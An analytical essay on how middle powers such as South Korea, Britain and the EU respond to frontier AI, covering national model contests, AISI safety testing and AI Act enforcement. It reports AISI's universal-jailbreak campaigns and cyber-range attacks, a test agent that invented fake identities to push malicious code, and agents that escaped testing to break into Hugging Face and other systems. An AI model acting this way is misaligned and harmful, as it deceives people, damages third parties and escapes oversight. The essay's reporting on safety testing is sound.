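In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports. NC AI had come last. Naver's model processed images and sound with components from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry decided that every component had to be trained from scratch. Naver said it could replace the Qwen components. According to Kan and colleagues, the rules on this were unclear until after the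 teams had submitted their models.

The ministry then held an extra selection and filled the vacancy with Motif, according to DigitalToday's *Motif Technologies joins Korea's indigenous AI foundation model project*. The ministry later eliminated Motif, even though by August its model had the best benchmark results of the four that remained. It scored 47 points, ten more than Upstage, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score.

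Benchmarks counted for only 40% of the marks, while expert reviewers decided 35% and users 25%. Motif came last with both groups. The gaps between teams were widest in the user scores, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Kan and colleagues call the result "baffling" and note that users knew which company's model they were trying, which may have favoured well-known companies. Experts also graded criteria such as future plans, where a large company has an advantage. Usability is a sensible test for a model that ministries and factories will use. But if the government mainly wanted to approach the frontier, dropping Motif worked against that aim, because Motif had come closest.

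None of the teams had come very close to the 95% target. Leading American models scored between 61 and 63 on the same version of the index, and Motif scored about three-quarters of that. The ministry calculated that meeting the target would have required more than 57. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said the gap had widened since April, when Anthropic previewed its Mythos model. Because the target rose as the leading models improved, it had become much harder to reach than it looked a year earlier.

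The government responded with a separate, much larger frontier project, which it plans to start in March 2027. It would invest 4.7 trillion won in return for equity, so that the public shares in any profits, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Companies would have to match the public money. With full matching, the project would have about $7 billion, around 6% of Leicht's estimate for one year. The ministry could choose a lead developer as early as February, according to *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (The Standard, 2026).

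The project's 10,000 new Nvidia chips are far more than the 1,000 that each surviving team receives now, but still few by American standards. Motif's 768 chips draw less than two megawatts, so even if the new ones need twice as much power each, 10,000 of them would draw about 50 megawatts. Thinking Machines' deal is for at least twenty times that much power.

Ryu seems to know this. On 2 October he told the ministry's press corps that it was unrealistic to aim to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies (Ahn, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). He thinks South Korea can build something close to China's best open models, which he says would solve a great many problems. That would still leave the country some distance behind the frontier, although the president has described the goal as "world-leading performance".

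The original competition continues, with two finalists due in February 2027. The finalists can join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both programmes, because companies and public bodies would prefer the frontier model if it succeeds. Another academic, Choi Kyoung-jin, wants the government to say exactly what it is aiming for, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

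South Korea's $919 billion data centre plan differs from both programmes. SK Group, GS Group and Naver are due to build the first 8.4 gigawatts, and Kan and colleagues expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. The data centres would allow a future government to mount a bigger national effort, unless the owners had already sold the computing time.

### Mistral's position

The French developer Mistral builds models to sell to businesses and has not had to win a government tournament to keep developing them. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what subsidies can achieve, but they give a good idea of what Europe's best-known developer can build.

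In October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The ranking compares a preview of Large 4 with the leading Chinese open models on version 4.3.2 of the index that the South Korean ministry used.

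| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 45 | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 44 | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 42 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39 | $0.27 |
| Large 4 Preview | Mistral | 38 | $1.13 |

Source: Tom's Hardware.

Large 4's score of 38 isn't directly comparable with Motif's 47, because Motif's score comes from an older version of the index. If Artificial Analysis is right about Large 4's rank, Large 4 must have beaten Motif's model on the new version. The table also leaves out closed American models, so it shows how far Mistral is from the best open models rather than from the frontier.

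Mistral's Large 4 was eight points behind Xiaomi's model, which is about the same size, and cost nearly nine times as much per task at list price. A launch discount halved its cost. Price matters to a government that hopes companies will choose a European model voluntarily. If they won't, the government will have to subsidise the model's use as well as its development, or require public bodies to buy it.

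Mistral's best case is in cyber security, a specialised field where it is competitive but doesn't lead. Large 4 scored 82% on one of Artificial Analysis's cyber tests, which involves finding and exploiting software flaws. The company calls this the highest score of any model. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 0% and 1% on that test, declined some of the tasks in the group, so it wasn't a full comparison. On another test in the group, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 scored 16%. Over the whole group, Large 4 tied with the much smaller GLM-5.3-Flash and was six points behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

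There may still be a market for that. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mistral released the weights at the end of October, so customers can run the model on their own machines. A bank or ministry that fears another cut-off may value this more than eight points on an index.

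### Can followers catch up cheaply?

The usual objection to estimates like Leicht's is that followers have already come close for far less money. The argument became famous through DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, whose December 2024 technical report put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million. That figure covered chip rental for the final training run. It left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated, and also salaries. A new entrant would have to pay for all of these before it could attempt the final run.

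DeepSeek may also have saved money by learning from its competitors. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with its models. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much it helped. If it helped a lot, DeepSeek's own spending understates the real cost of its model, because OpenAI paid for part of the work.

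Motif is better evidence for the objection, because the published estimate of its costs includes experiments. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for its latest model, Motif 3, cost about $15 million at current prices. The company has fewer than 30 people and has raised $17 million. Yet in August its model was comfortably ahead of the best American open models, including one from Nvidia. Kan and colleagues conclude that every major state could easily afford to train a nearly state-of-the-art open model.

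That $15 million excludes salaries, data and the chips needed to serve the public. Motif's low marks from users also suggest that its benchmark score overstated its quality. Motif developed its own architecture and training software, so it probably didn't simply copy another model, but its training data may still have contained other models' answers. Even so, Motif has shown that a modest model under national control is cheap. A government could pay for ten such attempts with less than half of the South Korean competition's $350 million.

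Motif has not shown that closing the rest of the gap to the frontier is cheap. It was still 14 to 16 points behind the leading American models, and Kan and colleagues say that a gap of more than ten points has almost always meant a step change in ability. South Korean developers who had themselves worked on low budgets told the ministry that competing at the frontier would need a different scale of investment. They had a reason to say so, since they might receive the money, but the scores support their claim.

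Following could also become harder. In an essay written before the American cut-off, Leicht argues that following is easiest early in a technical paradigm, when followers can still copy simple improvements. He adds that newer models often use more computation per answer, so a country may need a lot of hardware even to run a free model.

The American government might also object to a successful follower, and would have more reason to stop it the more it succeeded. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Leicht considers a country that stays reliably four months behind the frontier and gives its models away. The United States would have only four months to prepare its defences before everyone, including terrorists, had the same capabilities, and American companies would have the same four months to sell an exclusive product before a free one undercut them.

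### When would a middle power need its own frontier model?

Given the cost, a government needs a very good reason to want a frontier model of its own. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out what that reason would have to be. Leicht, who had previously argued against such projects, wrote the essay just after the American cut-off of June 2026.

His argument has two main premises. One is that the best AI systems are so much better than the rest that they give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. The other is that nobody can rely on the United States to share them, because a president with few constraints can cut off access at short notice. If both are true, a country must own a frontier system or be at the mercy of those who do, so almost any sacrifice to get one is justified. He also assumes that no cheaper approach could overtake today's large models. If one could, a country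 could bet on that instead.

Leicht thinks that no business would do this unaided. He points out that Elon Musk's xAI, already close to the frontier, has started renting its computing power to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that there is little profit in being second-best. Governments would have to pay, and no single middle power could afford it. He therefore proposes a coalition built around the EU, Canada and Australia. Its members would commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, so that the United States couldn't easily tempt them to leave one at a time. They would have to keep going despite American trade pressure and opposition from their own voters.

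He offers the essay both as a plan and as a possible demonstration that the idea is hopeless. He still considers bargaining for access the best option. A $500 billion project would be very expensive insurance in either of two cases. If second-best models turn out to be good enough, a middle power can use those. If the United States proves fairly dependable, the middle power can buy access and spend its money on using AI well.

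The evidence for his premises is mixed. The June cut-off supports the second, though he says it was a side effect of a domestic security decision and not aimed at allies, and the United States later lifted it. Whether the first holds probably depends on the task. Ryu's claim that a model near China's best would solve a great many problems implies that the frontier premium, the advantage of the best systems over cheaper ones, is small for most work. But his ministry justifies the frontier project partly by cyber threats, where a few months' advantage could matter a great deal. A government that needs the best model only for cyber defence would need to secure access for far fewer uses than one that needs it for the whole economy.

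Other writers prefer bargaining too. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht by a writer using the name guywj, suggests that middle powers first pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain and use it to demand access. Forethought, a research organisation, advises them to host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, and to be ready to turn to China if the United States refuses. That threat would be risky because many of these countries depend on the United States for defence.

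In his earlier essay, Leicht recommended that countries build on what AI can't easily replace. He expects factories, robots, specialised data and chip-making equipment to become more valuable as intelligence gets cheaper, because people need them to turn good ideas into products. A country strong in one of these should invest in it, he argued, which would leave the country with better factories even if AI disappoints. It should also buy enough chips to run essential models at home, and offer to be a useful industrial partner to the United States in exchange for AI.

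Some countries have more bargaining power than others. The Netherlands makes chip-making machines that the whole industry needs, and Japan is strong in robotics. Leicht suggested to 80,000 Hours that other countries link parts of their national industry to American developers, which want financing, data and a place in established supply chains. A trailing government with none of those to offer can still afford a modest model of its own, but it will have little to bargain with for access to the best ones.

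## What can safety spending achieve from behind the frontier?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several of the world's most capable models before their public release, even though the British government doesn't control a frontier developer. The institute's annual budget is less than Leicht's proposed frontier project would cost in a day. AISI's main obstacle is access rather than money, because nearly all the models it most wants to test belong to American companies that can refuse.

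### Testing by agreement

AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It was already testing models in 2024, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

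The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) shows how little an access agreement can require. Google DeepMind promises AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, along with joint research, for 36 months. The memorandum doesn't define priority access or set a penalty for withholding a model, and it is voluntary and not legally binding. It also covers the use of Google's AI in schools and government departments, which makes the government a possible customer of a company whose products it tests. To address this, the memorandum states that taking part won't help or harm Google in competitions for public contracts.

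AISI runs two main kinds of test. In a capability test, it measures what a model could do for an attacker, usually with the developer's safeguards switched off. In a safeguard test, it tries to get past the safeguards. Both need more access than an ordinary customer has.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test that UK AISI began in May 2025, attacking the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also stopped its software from banning the testers' accounts. AISI looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past the protections on many different requests. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and AISI tried again. The teams met about once a week until the products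 came out that summer.

### The 2026 cyber tests

AISI's best-known capability test was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

The first part of the evaluation in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* consisted of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. On the harder tasks, each model had an average of five runs of up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

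Such challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore also used simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

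Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the test showed that Mythos Preview could finish the attack but not how reliably. The network was also an easy target in some ways, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

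| Published | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None | AISI |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Shah |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Shah |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Engadget |
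| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Engadget |

The May results come from a retest quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. The result on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, is more informative because no model had completed it before.

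AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with no deliberately planted way in. It expected the range to last for the rest of the year, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the cost of the model's fastest run at about $50 and a typical run at $168. The older GPT-6 Astra also solved the range in every run it completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

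AISI regards these results as a minimum, since a bigger budget or human help could improve them. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several features that made the test easier, including the absence of human defenders, a Windows security feature that AISI had to turn off, and a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A real company with a competent security team might have stopped the models.

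AISI's forecasts have become outdated just as fast. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. So even an institute that only measures the frontier has to keep up with it. If a test takes five months to build and the first model tested passes it, the institute needs to start building the next test immediately.

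### Did developers change anything?

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that they changed their safeguards because of government tests. In the 2025 work, OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI. Some led to product fixes and others to changes in policy enforcement. OpenAI also trained its classifiers further; these are the AI filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI says AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

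Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a deeper change. Government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges to evade Anthropic's classifiers, and the company restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness rather than block only that method. But Anthropic credits AISI jointly with the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so outsiders can't tell how much AISI contributed. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also mentions "concrete security improvements", but it refers readers to the companies' own posts, so it adds little independent confirmation.

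A less comfortable case came from AISI's cyber tests in August 2026. AISI had given models internet access with the developers' cyber safeguards off, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. AISI's finding probably contributed, but Anthropic was also investigating three break-ins by its models that it had disclosed in July, and might have made the same changes anyway.

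There is little evidence, and most of it comes from companies that have good reason to look cooperative. It covers only safeguards, containment and monitoring. None of these accounts describes a developer delaying a release or giving up a capability because of what AISI found. Other testers might have found some of the same flaws, since OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of tests on its biological safeguards across three campaigns and used several outside partners.

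### Safety research

An evaluation can go out of date within months, but a good method for making models safer may also work on the next generation. AISI does some of its research on such methods with developers. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a partnership in which it shares models, data and ideas with AISI, and the two publish joint findings. One topic is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working toward an answer. If that reasoning reveals a plan to deceive the user, a monitor could catch it before the model acts.

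Access matters for safety research too, because researchers can't study a closed model's reasoning if its developer hides it. They also need the developer to adopt what they find. For example, a published monitoring technique won't make OpenAI's next model safer unless OpenAI uses it.

Research tools spread more easily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. It also reports that ten other countries have set up bodies similar to AISI, often with British help. A new institute in one of those countries can start from Inspect and spend its money on other things.

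Canada and Germany are taking a different approach by funding LawZero, which presumably needs less access to other companies' models because it is building its own AI. LawZero will still need someone to use its design, and frontier companies already have their own.

### Resilience

In late November 2026 an AI-assisted cyber attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Millions of claimants still couldn't use many of its online services on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. The government hasn't said who was responsible. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that recent AI-assisted attacks also targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission.

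After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also told them to take old systems offline, disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet and practise responding to incidents. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, said only the urgency of this advice was new.

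Most of this work, such as replacing a hospital's old servers, needs no access to a frontier model. Hospitals were vulnerable to cyberattacks long before AI could carry them out. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) cites a 2017 attack that disrupted hospitals across England.

Early access helps defenders because they can use a powerful model to find their own flaws before criminals have anything as good. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to companies and other organisations that maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. A June extension to partner countries added 150 organisations, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A government outside the programme could still fix its old servers, but it had to wait for others to find and repair flaws in widely shared software.

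Different threats also require different kinds of resilience. Better computer security would protect a hospital's records, but protecting its patients in an engineered pandemic would require disease detection, vaccines and protective equipment.

### Who pays and who benefits

Safety research is close to what economists call a public good. When AISI helps fix a safeguard in ChatGPT, everyone who uses ChatGPT or is affected by its use is safer, whether or not their government paid for the work. British taxpayers get a small part of the benefit. OpenAI also benefits because its product becomes safer and easier to sell.

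Suppose, using invented figures, that a country with 3% of the world's exposure to AI harm has £100 million to spend. It could fund safety research that would prevent £1 billion of expected harm, spread evenly around the world, or strengthen its hospital networks, which would prevent £150 million, 90% of it at home.

| Use of £100 million | Harm prevented worldwide | Harm prevented at home | Net gain at home |
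|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | £1,000 million | £30 million | −£70 million |
| Hospital networks | £150 million | £135 million | +£35 million |

The research does nearly seven times as much good in total, but a finance minister who counts only domestic benefits will choose the hospitals. The research would have to prevent more than £3.3 billion of harm to pay for itself at home.

If ten such countries split the cost of the research, each would pay £10 million and avoid £30 million of harm, a net gain of £20 million. But if one refused and the other nine funded nine-tenths of the research, the one that refused would pay nothing and still avoid about £27 million of harm. Every country has the same incentive to refuse, so the group may never fund the research.

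Some safety work brings extra benefits that only the paying country receives. The research in the example would be worth funding if these came to more than £70 million. One possible benefit is early warning. AISI gave the Zero Energy findings to Prime Minister Andy Burnham before publication, and the NCSC helped to design the range and had its advice ready when the results came out. AISI then published the main findings, so other countries got much of the same warning free, but later and in less detail.

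Influence over developers would be another such benefit, and a potentially valuable one. Whether a trailing government can have any is disputed.

### Can a middle power influence the frontier?

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that middle powers can't steer AI development in the United States or China and should stop trying. He thinks no American government will let other countries dictate what its AI companies do, because the technology is too important and resisting foreign pressure is an easy political win. He adds that trying uses up scarce staff and goodwill, and makes safety look like a foreign scheme to hold American companies back. Governments that try must also ask their voters to pay for a global mission that benefits their own country only indirectly.

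He would rather have governments prepare for AI's effects, which in the illustration means choosing the hospitals. He expects criminals to target rich middle powers early, because they have plenty to steal and their governments may be slow to adopt defences. He recommends speeding up defensive technology and paying for it as part of the rearmament already under way in Europe and East Asia. He expects this to be easier to fund than a global mission because it serves a plain national interest.

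Leicht's examples are mostly laws, treaties and campaigns. An institute that tests by invitation is different, because developers agree to the tests and may find them useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI's skilled staff and independence from both AI superpowers let it act as an honest broker on technical questions. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, made a similar argument after the Mythos Preview test, telling reporters that many countries wanted to learn from AISI. In November 2026 Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation with AISI on testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

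The changes to safeguards partly support the reply to Leicht. AISI's expertise gave it a say in how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their products, which Britain couldn't have got through a United Nations resolution. It has also helped AISI shape how other governments test AI. But there is no sign that AISI has affected which models the companies build or how fast they build them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published the Zero Energy results. The company said the public version had stricter safeguards than the one AISI tested, which is consistent with AISI influencing safeguards but not the pace of development.

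Evidence for Leicht's argument grew stronger in autumn 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time it had left AISI out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation, which began "Because they're American companies". Britain had no contract or law it could use to require access.

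The White House dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the decision as part of a softer American position on AI safety, and notes that two days earlier Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. British persuasion may have helped, but a general shift in attitude in Washington would explain the reversal just as well.

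So Leicht seems right about the direction of AI development, but his argument applies less to the details of safeguards, where a small expert team can be useful. His preferred policy also depends on some of AISI's work. The NCSC called for urgent action because AISI had measured a jump in AI's ability to attack a network. A government that spent everything on defences would have to get that information from the developers or from another country.

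### Working without access

If developers stopped cooperating, AISI could still test their models after release, like any other customer. But it would have to test them with the public safeguards in place, and could only guess at what lay behind those safeguards. As Ticong points out, it would also miss the period before launch when a developer can still change the safeguards. Missing that period matters less for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can still fix problems after release. After CAISI found a way to hijack the released ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The loss is much more serious for an open model, because the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

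The compensating advantage of an open model is that an institute can download it too. The institute can then remove the safeguards and run as many tests as its chips allow, without permission from the US government or American AI companies. The results are a good guide to what criminals can already run for themselves, but they provide little evidence about dangers that only the best closed models pose.

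AISI could also put more staff on work that depends less on secrets. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it develop Inspect into an industry standard and help set the requirements for British firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. They also want research on how to identify AI agents and trace their actions, which might have helped Australia notice the intruder in its Medicare portal. They warn against giving AISI too many tasks, because its technical staff are its most important asset and are few.

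Other testers may fill part of the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its internal models and systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. One of them, Apollo Research, is among the safety firms that have grown up around AISI in Britain. These groups may learn more about OpenAI's models than AISI does, and they have promised to publish reports. But their access also depends on OpenAI's permission, and they have no duty to warn the British government first.

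## Can a government regulate AI systems that it does not build?

The Australian government can set conditions for selling an AI model to Australians, even though it can't order a company in California to redesign the model. The European Union has gone furthest with this approach. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models that break EU rules, wherever they are based. By early December it hadn't fined any. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against two American companies over models that escaped during testing. That is an awkward first case, because a law about market access has the least force before a product is released.

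### Why a foreign developer might comply

A foreign developer can obey a country's rules, leave the country, or stay and break the rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that a market earns it €500 million a year and that compliance costs €50 million. Obeying is better than leaving. But if the developer expects only a 10% chance of a €300 million fine, breaking the rules costs it €30 million on average, which is less than compliance. If the regulator can also take the product off the market for a year, the same 10% chance adds €50 million to that average cost, bringing it to €80 million and making compliance the cheapest choice.

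A country worth €20 million a year to the developer would lose the product under the same rules. It could do better by copying a larger market's rules, because the developer has already paid for most of the tests and paperwork. In a related pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect", companies often follow EU rules worldwide because a single version of a product is cheaper to make.

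Italy provided an early example in 2023 of a government regulating an AI system it did not build. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. About four weeks later, the service returned with an age check and clearer privacy information. Those changes were easy to make, so the case is weak evidence that a government could make a developer redesign or delay its best model.

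Market rules fail most obviously when a developer withdraws its product, but delayed releases are more common. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handled both images and text in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A delay of a few months may be worthwhile if it makes a product safer. But it also leaves local companies without the newest tools for finding flaws in their own software, while criminals abroad may already have them. A developer can also sell a safer version in Europe and a less safe one elsewhere, and someone could use the less safe version to attack a European hospital.

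The developer's home government can also retaliate. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could escalate tensions with the United States. Washington could restrict access to American models or impose tariffs on cars, which would hurt carmakers who have no part in the dispute. A small country that relies on the United States for defence has even more to lose.

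Market rules give a government the least control over models that a developer uses only internally, because there is no sale to forbid. They also give it little control over open models that people have already downloaded.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. A developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their products, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

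The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can contest this. The developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model, so it should hear about some models before release.

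Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the law. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it.

The Commission says its first tool is technical discussions with developers. If these aren't enough, its AI Office can demand information or access to a model, require safety measures, and restrict the model's sale or have it recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with €20 billion in sales could face a fine of up to €600 million.

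### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined the informal discussions. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

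The Commission then turned to the summer's escapes. On 9 July an OpenAI agent taking a cyber security test exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and OpenAI's agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, helped by weak passwords and a test environment mistakenly left connected to the internet.

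Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 6 November it asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The AI Office received their replies on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, 2026).

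Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect the Commission to open proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

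The Act gives the Commission some support, because it requires developers of the riskiest models to assess risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model can fall under the Act without a public release. But the official's reading has a practical weakness, because if the rules start to apply only when a model escapes, the Commission can punish poor containment afterwards but can't inspect it beforehand.

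The reporting duty has gaps too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told reporters in Lisbon that companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that she also said companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A reporting law can't fix that unless it also requires companies to monitor their agents.

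The AI Office may also have too few people to check what developers tell it. The policy group Pour Demain considers the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In a November open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The Commission has started to respond by hiring more staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), and by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

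### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which had been due in August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), rules for uses such as recruitment, credit checks and policing will now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys from 2 August 2028. The law's stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

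The Omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce them. It also kept earlier bans on practices such as social scoring, which carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Developers of existing systems got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect.

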